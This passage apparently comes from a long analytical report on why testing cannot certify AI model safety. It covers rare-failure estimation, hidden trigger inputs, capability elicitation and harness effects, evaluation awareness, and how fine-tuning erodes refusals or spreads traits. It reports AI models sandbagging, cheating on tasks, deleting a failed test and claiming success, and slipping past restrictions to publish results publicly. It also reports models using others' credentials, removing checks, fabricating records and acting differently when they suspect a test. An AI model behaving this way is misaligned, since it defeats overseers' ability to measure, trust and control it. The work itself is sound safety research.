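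The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the failure. In one version, the tester takes the vector from which the model computes its final scores in each run, splits it into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors from 65,536 runs, and the tester counts how many would produce the rare output. This assumes the two parts vary independently, which may not be true.

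Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because some failures are easier to estimate than to find. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output from SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, but treating the function as random makes the probability of that output easy to estimate.

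These experiments are a long way from certifying a chatbot. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, so most were nonsense, and each output was a single token. A harmful plan takes many tokens and can be worded in countless ways.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found another weakness in Wu and Hilton's comparison, which adjusted each method's results using the true rates because many estimates were zero. A certifier would not have those rates. Parulekar and Liu built a method that reaches a rare event in stages, just as nine successive one-in-ten chances multiply to one in a billion. It often did better than the strongest earlier extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate,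 which a certifier would probably prefer to underestimating. These experiments also used models with at most four layers.

### When a rare trigger controls the behaviour

Failures that are rare in testing are most dangerous when they are common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow. A customer in a snowy region would drive in snow on nearly every trip.

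Srivastava's main theorem compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs. Let ε be the share of triggers in the tests, δ their share in real use, and L how much more harm the unsafe model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any way of estimating the risk from m random tests, the average error on at least one of the two models is at least

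(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

Suppose triggers make up one test prompt in 100,000 but half of all real prompts, and one model fails on every trigger while another never fails. With 1,000 tests, there is a 99% chance that no trigger appears. The two models then give identical results, so the tester has to give both the same estimate, although the first fails on half of real prompts. The formula gives an average error of at least 12 percentage points. After 300,000 tests that minimum falls to 0.6 points, because the tests have probably included a trigger. This agrees with the rule of three, as does Srivastava's example, in which finding a one-in-1,000 trigger with 95% confidence takes 2,996 tests.

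The theorem follows from its assumptions, but it covers only testers who draw prompts at random. For testers who choose each prompt based on earlier answers, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound, (εL/4) × (1 − mε). In the example above, that is an error of about 0.00025 percentage points. The bound is so small because the triggers in its proof are placed at random, which makes them as rare in real use as in the tests.

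A third theorem does allow for triggers that never appear in tests but appear constantly in use, even when testers choose their own prompts. It assumes the model contains a cryptographic lock that opens only for inputs that the people running the system can create. Finding such an input by black-box testing would then be computationally infeasible. The result depends on a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption, and on testers being unable to compute the lock's function themselves.

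These constructions show that black-box tests are not enough for every possible model. Srivastava notes that they are worst-case constructions and do not imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

The proposed way around these limits is to look inside the model with a probe, but Srivastava's comparison of the two approaches is uneven because only the white-box examiner gets samples from real use. If half of real prompts contain the trigger, a black-box tester given ten real prompts would find it 99.9% of the time. Most of the benefit in that example therefore comes from having realistic prompts, which a developer could collect through a limited release. The probe would matter more if the failures were hard to recognise from the outputs.

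### Where statistical bounds are good enough

Statistical bounds work best for a narrow use, where their assumptions are easiest to meet. Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort incoming letters among ten departments. It can draw test letters at random from last year's post, and a clerk can tell whether each was sorted correctly. If 3,000 letters produce no errors and the hospital receives 100 a day, it can expect at most about one misdirected letter every ten days. Someone will usually notice and forward it. The hospital doesn't need to understand the model's weights, and it can keep checking a sample of letters in case the post changes.

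Levy and Perl's braking example includes a way to extend this to systems with more serious failures. They divide the conditions of use into categories, such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and add up the risks:

total risk ≈ sum of (how often each condition occurs × how often the system fails in it)

If glare occurs 1% of the time and the system fails in glare at most once in 10,000 times, glare contributes at most one failure in a million. Testers can show that the system meets the one-in-10,000 limit by running 30,000 tests in glare without a failure. With ordinary driving they would need about three million tests, because 99% of them would contain no glare. Even with targeted testing, showing a total failure rate of at most one in a billion would take far too many tests.

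The sum's accuracy depends on the list of conditions and the estimates of how often they occur. An engineer who knows cameras and roads can draw up a reasonable list, and a monitor can switch the car to a safer fallback when it meets a condition not on the list. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable list, because its users can ask for anything and some look for cases the testers left out.

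## Why tests can miss what a model can do

Running more tests doesn't help much if the testing method doesn't bring out what the model can do. Suppose a tester asks a model 3,000 times to find a known security flaw in a program, and it fails every time. A colleague then gives the same model a debugger and lets it run the program, and it finds the flaw on the first attempt. The 3,000 failures only showed how the model did when it couldn't run or debug the program.

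One success can outweigh all those failures because only the best attempt counts towards a capability. If s stands for a set-up (the prompts, tools, harness and extra training that the testers use), the capability is the best score from any set-up within the stated effort:

C = max score(s)

Testers try only some of the possible set-ups, so their best result is a lower bound on the best the model can do. Trying another set-up can raise that bound but never lower it. Showing that the model cannot do something requires an upper bound, which failed attempts alone don't provide.

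Successes need checking too, because the model may have seen the answer in its training data or found it in a file that the testers forgot to remove. Once they have ruled that out, a success shows that the model can do the task. A failure is harder to interpret. The prompt may have been confusing, the software running the test may have deleted notes the model needed, or the model may have refused or deliberately done worse than it could, which is called sandbagging.

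### From a test score to an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound: a number that particular models will not exceed, on some measure of risk, in a particular use. It has four steps. For a claim about hacking, they might go like this:

1. Choose a measure of risk. Here it could be the chance that an amateur who uses the model for a week breaks into a small company's network. The developer wants to show that this is below 10%.
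2. Build a proxy task. Nobody can run the test on real companies, so the testers set up practice networks with similar or weaker defences.
3. Elicit the capability. Specialists spend a week getting the model to do its best, with good tools and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They break into 4% of the practice networks.
4. Extrapolate to real use. The developer adds a margin for whatever the specialists and the practice networks missed. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the bound is 9%.

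In short,

risk in use ≤ best score on the proxy task + margin

and the 4% needs its own allowance for the number of tests behind it.

The bound fails if real networks are easier to break into than the practice ones, or if the specialists are worse at using the model than the people they stand in for. Redwood Research thinks developers can often judge the second risk by comparing the two groups' skills and labour. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model, and its members are probably more skilled. But no team can stand in for every machine-learning researcher in the world, so a developer who publishes a model's weights can't get a lasting bound this way. A developer who keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the evaluation as tools and training methods improve.

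The hardest condition to check is that the model doesn't hold back. Redwood Research lists several reasons it might: it may be deliberately underperforming ("sandbagging"), it may avoid harmful tasks even after training meant to make it help with everything, or it may imitate how a person would do the task when another approach would work better for the model. Developers' two main remedies are to prompt a "helpful-only" model, trained to comply with every request, or to fine-tune the model on some tasks like the dangerous one and then measure it on others.

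Fine-tuning works if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the training penalises it for doing so, but neither condition is certain to hold. If evaluators have only ten dangerous tasks and train the model on five, its full effort on those doesn't guarantee full effort on the five kept for measurement. A grader who can't tell an excellent answer from a good one can't give the excellent one a higher reward. Training the model on human demonstrations may even teach it a worse method. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the experts might lose a habit that helps it.

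Developers can look for signs of sandbagging, such as a score that falls below the trend from earlier models, or a model that fails easy questions but answers hard ones. These signs are less useful for abilities with no clear trend. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, treats sandbagging as a possible problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, whether a person instructs the model to underperform or the model does so unprompted.

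An upper bound of this kind seems reasonable when the task is narrow, the type of attacker is specified and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The margin is the weakest part because there is no theory for working out how large it should be. Developers can only look at how much scores have changed in the past when someone improved the set-up, and sometimes the changes have been large.

### Two scores on the same day

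ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which agents play unfamiliar games without instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to the website Agentpedia, the score rewards both completing levels and doing so with few actions. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) reported on 3 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with a custom adapter.

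Both scores came from the same model weights. The lower score came from the Standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With the Standard harness, the model is more like someone solving a long puzzle with short notes to remember earlier attempts.

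The higher-scoring run also cost less. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a cost of $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%, and the programmer Simon Willison gives $19,000 for the run that scored 99.9%.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It blamed the model's poor score partly on the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning and, when the conversation grew too long, deleted the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the conversation roughly tripled the score on the benchmark's public games, according to Agentpedia, and cut the number of output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI argued that this set-up was closer to how it trains the model and how customers use it.

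Which score is right depends on what the score is for. Giving every model the same interface makes sense when comparing models from several companies, but certifying a capability limit requires the higher score, because someone who wants to misuse a model will pick the harness that works best. Keeping the model's own reasoning gives it no new information about the games, so the higher score here still seems to describe mainly the model. That would be less true if the harness did part of the task itself.

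Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on this benchmark. GPT-6 Astra would have needed them when tested with one harness but not with the other. Adding a 10-point margin to the lower score would not have brought it above 80%, because the two scores were 37.2 points apart. The rule would have to specify the harness, or require developers to report the best score that anyone could get within a stated budget.

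### When a model cheats on the test

A time horizon measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has the agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the agent's success rate and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this length is human working time, not how long the agent can run. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, but it may finish them much faster.

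METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. Cheating here roughly means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended. Testers can count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success or discard it, and this choice can affect the result more than anything else in the data.

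Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on the other six. The table shows its success rate under each rule, next to the time horizons that R&D World reports for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Ten-task example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 2 of 10, or 20% | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 2 of 4, or 50% | 71 hours |
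| Count as success | 8 of 10, or 80% | over 270 hours |

METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure. Discarding those attempts instead leaves only four tasks in the example, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it removed data from several of the longest tasks, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes were among the most informative. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400. The estimate of over 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, was far beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

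Lack of access was probably not the problem, because OpenAI had given METR the final model, a version METR calls "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because METR had received sensitive information.

The lowest figure counts only the model's honest work. A model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it properly, so a certificate cannot treat this figure as an upper bound on the model's ability. To find out, testers would have to repair the tasks so that cheating no longer works and run them again. The cheating is also evidence against a different claim, that the model will not break rules to reach a goal.

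### When a model recognises a test

A model's guess about whether it is being tested can also change the result. Models have been fairly good at telling tests from real use for some time, an ability called evaluation awareness. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine models had to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. On transcripts of agents using tools, it scored 0.95, close to the human reviewers' 0.996. All the models guessed "test" too often.

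#### How training made it more common

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, examines a broader habit than suspecting a test. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether it is being tested.

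The researchers tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. They gave each version alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and used another model to flag relevant passages in the written reasoning. The share of samples in which o3 noted that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage of training contained no alignment tasks. That share stayed at zero on ability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

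In one test, metagaming became steadily more common even though the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives seem to matter more. In a question-and-answer test, reasoning about the evaluation increased over training when the researchers told the model that a score above some threshold would stop its deployment, but not when they said a score below it would.

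Later training had mixed effects. In a coding test with an impossible task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples between the end of that stage and o3's release. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had become more honest or had stopped writing such thoughts down. In the question-and-answer test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Deliberate underperformance, which would invalidate an upper bound on capability, also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8% of samples.

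#### Does it make models look safer?

The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test, so testers overestimate its safety. Some evidence for this comes from an earlier experiment with OpenAI, reported by Apollo Research, in which special training reduced o3's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests. According to The Decoder, covert actions increased when the researchers removed statements about being in a test from the model's reasoning, and decreased when they added such statements. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when nothing looks like a test. Similarly, in the blackmail experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, suppressing a model's internal signs of suspicion led to more blackmail.

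OpenAI has also found the opposite, that models can behave worse in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a task, and the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

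The models certainly noticed the test. They mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of the real cases. What mattered more was what they thought the test was for:

| What the model took the test to measure | How often it respected the warning |
|---|---|
| Respect for warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resistance to malicious planted instructions (wrong) | 22.8% |
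| All attempts | 46.1% |

The wrong guess is understandable, since a model that takes a warning for text planted by an attacker may think that ignoring it is the safe thing to do. These figures alone can't show that the guess caused the behaviour, because a confusing warning might produce both the wrong guess and the failure. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and stating the wrong one lowered it.

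This is better evidence than most because it compares tests with real use and includes an experiment, but it covers only six models from one company, and the researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately. The real cases may also be unusual. In the metagaming study, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations. The rates here may be much higher partly because of the choice of cases, since a task with a warning in it looks more like a test than ordinary programming does. The studies also used different models and measures, however.

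An experiment at Anthropic also found worse behaviour under test-like conditions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them flawed or impossible. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but still refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It became willing to help with such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

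Whether a test makes a model look better or worse than it is in real use seems to depend on the model, the test and what the model predicts will earn a good mark, so certifiers can't assume that certificates err on the side of caution. A certifier could try to measure the gap between test results and real use and correct for it, but measuring a new model's gap requires records of real use. A correction taken from an earlier model could be badly off, because the six gaps that Hsu and Arnesen found differ by up to 27 points.

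In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 measures the model's awareness of being tested but gives hardly any estimate of how that awareness affects its behavior. In 43% of audit transcripts, investigators with interpretability tools linked the model's recognition of a test to a particular choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Evaluators can't use these percentages to adjust a safety result without knowing whether the choices became better or worse, and by how much.

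Models may also behave differently depending on who they think the user is. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, examined this in August 2026 and found small effects on average. This is reassuring for most users, but an average can be small even when a few cases show large effects, so a certificate that covers a particular group would need results for that group.

### Tests, monitoring and audits

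OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests with two other sources of evidence. Fixed tests make it easy to compare models and spot when a new one is worse, but they cover only known risks and become outdated. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can detect even a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

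OpenAI also monitors models during training and use. This avoids much of the problem with artificial tests, and outsiders can sometimes do it too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), another Transluce study, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of overstating success. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. Such records are good evidence of what models do but weak evidence of what they can do, because few users try to get the most dangerous behaviour out of them. They are also available only after the model is in use.

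OpenAI's third source is an audit in which AI agents use a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour. According to Infobae, these agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that stood in their way and fabricated records without telling the user. An audit is the closest of the three sources to elicitation. It can show that a behaviour is possible, but RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* notes that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often the problem occurs in real use.

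### A model that passed and a model that didn't

In 2026 OpenAI had one model whose problems its tests missed and another whose problems its tests found.

The first was a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, from July 2026, describes how the company gave staff limited access to the model after its usual tests and monitored what it did. Earlier models had generally stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions and published the results on a public website.

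The blog thezvi traces this to the training: OpenAI had taught the model not to give up, and the model applied that lesson to its restrictions too. Tests designed for shorter tasks gave it fewer chances to do so. If an agent had a 1% chance of crossing a boundary in each hour of work, a one-hour test would catch it 1% of the time, while a 100-hour job would include at least one violation with a probability of

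1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice the risk probably isn't constant, because a model may look for a way around a restriction only after the obvious approaches have failed.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. Monitoring worked here because few people had access and OpenAI could withdraw it. If OpenAI had certified the model on the original tests and released its weights, it could not have recalled them.

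The other model was GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported in September that OpenAI had dropped plans to release it in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it had permission to do. The tests found this problem before the public had the model, and OpenAI acted on it.

Tests may have exaggerated that problem, as the test of whether models heed warnings apparently did for other OpenAI models. But a company can reasonably delay a release without knowing the exact rate of failure in real use. To certify that GPT-6.1 Astra would stay within its permissions, OpenAI would have needed evidence of how the model behaved on long tasks, with unfamiliar tools and in situations that did not look like tests. A clean result on its existing tests would not have provided that evidence.

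## How new training data changes a model's capabilities

Test results describe the weights that were tested. Developers keep training models after testing them, to add a skill, fix a fault or adapt a model to one customer, and every round of training produces new weights. Developers could avoid a lot of testing if they could predict from the new training data what a model would gain or lose. But researchers have trained models on data that looked harmless or had nothing to do with safety, and some of the models changed in ways that few people would have guessed from the data.

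### How one update affects other tasks

Training adjusts every weight by the same rule:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, rises as that weight increases. The developer chooses the step size η, a small number. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in a weight and η is 0.1, the update lowers the weight by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

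The code computes the gradient only from the current training examples, but the model uses the same weights for other tasks too. When a developer takes a step for task A, the effect on task B is roughly

change in loss on B ≈ −η × (gradient for A · gradient for B)

where the dot is the dot product. Suppose a model has two weights, task A is writing recipes, and task B is refusing to help poison people. If the gradient for A is (2, 1), its dot product with itself is 5, and a step with η = 0.1 lowers the loss on recipes by about 0.5. If the gradient for B is (−1, 1), the dot product of the two is −1, so the loss on refusals rises by about 0.1. With a gradient of (1, −2) for B, the dot product would be zero and the refusals would stay as they were.

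A developer needs examples of B to calculate its gradient, so this check covers only the behaviours that someone thought to include. The formula is also accurate only for one small step. Both gradients change after each step, and fine-tuning may take thousands of steps.

Such training can be cheap. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, developers freeze the original weights and train two thin tables alongside each large one. For a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-8 update is

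W_new = W + B × A

where B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. The developer trains 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 0.4% of the table. All 16.8 million entries of W can still change, though only in patterns that those 65,536 numbers can produce. For a model with 200 such tables, the whole update would fit in a file of about 26 megabytes. *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method, offered it as an alternative to running a separate full copy of GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, for every task.

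Training sometimes needs only a small update. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. The company's researchers had expected this because reinforcement learning supplies so little information. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so 10,000 attempts give at most 10,000 bits, while the 65,536 numbers above can store about a million bits at 16 bits each.

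Two developers who train the same model on the same data can get equal scores but quite different weights if one uses LoRA and the other uses full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight tables with very different mathematical structures. The methods also require different settings, and Thinking Machines advises a step size about ten times larger for LoRA.

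### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Later fine-tuning can undo the refusals a developer trained into a model. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the usual objective is the average of −log p(answer | prompt) over the new training examples, much the same penalty as in the original training. If these examples contain no harmful requests and no refusals, the loss is the same whether or not the model still refuses harmful requests, so the refusals may or may not survive.

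In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on popular public datasets intended to make models more useful, going through each dataset once. Before and after the training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the table shows the share rated 5.

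| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of instructions that drew the most harmful kind of answer rose from 18 to 105. The damage was uneven, with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning consistently among the weaker categories. A test that covered only the stronger categories would have understated the damage.

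The training settings mattered as well as the data. Larger updates at each training step and smaller batches generally made the models more harmful, while more passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Qi and colleagues also tried mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. With 250 of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses after training was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. With 1,000, it was 22.1%, so adding more refusals did not return the model to its rate before training.

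They offer two possible explanations. The model may forget its earlier safety training, or training it to be more helpful may work against training it to refuse. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a summary for policymakers, Henderson, Qi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly removes safeguards and reveals behaviour that was already there. They point out that models they trained on a few harmful examples also complied with kinds of harmful requests that were not in the training data.

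If that is right, fine-tuning on harmless data mainly undermines claims about what a model *will not* do. A claim that it *cannot* do something may still hold if testers had already measured the ability in a version that did not refuse. A school that adapts a certified chatbot into a tutor and relies on the original refusals is still at risk, because the fine-tuning may have weakened them.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, caused substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though smaller than those caused by training on harmful data. The paper's own method, which tries to preserve the internal structure behind refusals, kept much more of the models' safety. This kind of protection can reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B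 on harmful data in a separate experiment, the protected model scored 63.5% on GSM8K and the unprotected one 72.5%.

The effect also occurs in models that process sound. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three such models on four harmless datasets. After training on certain selections of harmless recordings, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. This is a worst case, because the researchers used a filter to choose the recordings. Someone training on ordinary recordings should not expect so large a change.

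*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that a model relies on a routing step late in its computation to direct harmful requests to a refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning disrupts this step. This would explain why refusals are easy to lose and to restore. It would also mean that a model could still recognise harmful requests internally after it had stopped refusing them, so a probe that detects this recognition would be poor evidence that the refusals still work.

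### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also cause faults that are much harder to anticipate than weakened refusals, which developers know to look for. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers claimed that AI systems should rule over people. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

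In a comparison experiment, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, and the broad change did not appear. Both datasets contained the same kind of faulty code, so the code alone did not cause the change. One plausible interpretation is that the first dataset showed an assistant harming its users, and training strengthened that general pattern along with the specific skill.

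In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied what influences the effect. It is broad but uneven, so a model may answer some questions badly and others normally. They first varied how the step size changed during training, hoping to find a version that learned the narrow task just as well without the side effects, but found no strong example.

They had more success with prediction. Before the narrow training, they recorded the models' internal activity on the evaluation questions without any answers. This activity let them predict, to some extent, how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after the training. They also found that training shifted the internal activity on the training prompts and on the evaluation questions in moderately to highly similar ways, which fits the idea that the models had learned something more general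 than insecure code.

This helps certifiers only if they have access to the model's internal activity and already know which questions to ask. For example, a developer who had never thought to ask a coding assistant about its views on humanity would have had no relevant activity to record.

### Traits passed on through number sequences

In the insecure-code experiment, a careful reader could at least have noticed that something was wrong with the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models on data in which there was apparently nothing to notice. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, it has three steps:

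1. The researchers prompt one model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". Its output does not mention cats.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on those sequences and then ask for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes picks up the trait and gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers later reported it in Gemma-3-4B-it.

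A very small model shows how this could happen. Its output is w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, and the student's weights are both 0. The teacher is the same model except that its w2 is 1, which represents its trait. Cloud and colleagues created the trait with a prompt, but a changed weight is simpler to follow. The input (0, 1) stands for the question about animals, and (1, 0.5) stands for a sequence of numbers.

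The teacher outputs 0.5 for the number sequence, and the student outputs 0. One training step towards the teacher's output, with η = 0.4 and half the squared error as the loss, changes the student's weights to

(0, 0) + 0.4 × 0.5 × (1, 0.5) = (0.2, 0.1)

The student's output on the question about animals has now risen from 0 to 0.1, towards the teacher's output of 1, even though the student never trained on that question. This happened because the number sequence and the question both use w2, and because the two models were otherwise identical. A student that used its weights differently might learn something else from the same numbers.

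*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general subliminal learning is and attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method. If so, the same data could pass on a trait under one training method but not another, and developers could perhaps avoid the problem by changing methods. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is somewhat uncertain whether the explanation applies to the GPT models.

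Even a limited version of the effect matters to anyone who inspects training data, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. A reviewer could read every line of such a dataset, find nothing but numbers, and approve it.

### What a review of the data can and cannot catch

Reading the training data isn't enough to predict its effect on a model. In the formula for the effect of a step, the gradients for A and B both depend on the model's current weights as well as on the examples, so the same file can affect two models differently. In the audio experiments, what made a model most vulnerable depended on the design of its audio encoder, which a reviewer couldn't learn from the recordings alone.

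Reviewing training data catches some problems, and better reviewers catch more. Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful instructions through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 17 of them. GPT-4, given a detailed policy, gave all 100 the highest harm rating. But a dataset like Alpaca contains little or nothing that a reviewer should flag, and removing every such dataset would rule out almost all fine-tuning.

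Data review therefore works best for rejecting bad data. To approve an update, a developer has to test the resulting model, trained with the same settings and method as the version for release.

### Smooth losses and sudden abilities

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so developers can at least compare the result with an earlier version. Forecasting is harder when they train a larger model from scratch. As developers increase model size, data or computing power, average loss tends to fall along a smooth, surprisingly predictable curve called a scaling law. But scores on particular tasks may stay near zero across several model sizes and then rise sharply. Researchers named these unpredicted rises emergent abilities, which raised the worry that a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning.

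Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. Their argument starts from a loss that falls smoothly with the number of weights N:

loss per token = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

The chance of getting one token right is then p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly as the loss falls. If a task counts as correct only when all k tokens are right, and errors are independent, the score is about p^k. The table shows the effect on a ten-step task.

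| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The chance of getting a step right less than doubles from the first row to the last, but the chance of getting the whole task right grows about 600 times. A short test makes the jump look even larger. A model with a 0.1% chance per question would probably get nothing right on a 100-question test, and its developer might conclude that it lacked the ability.

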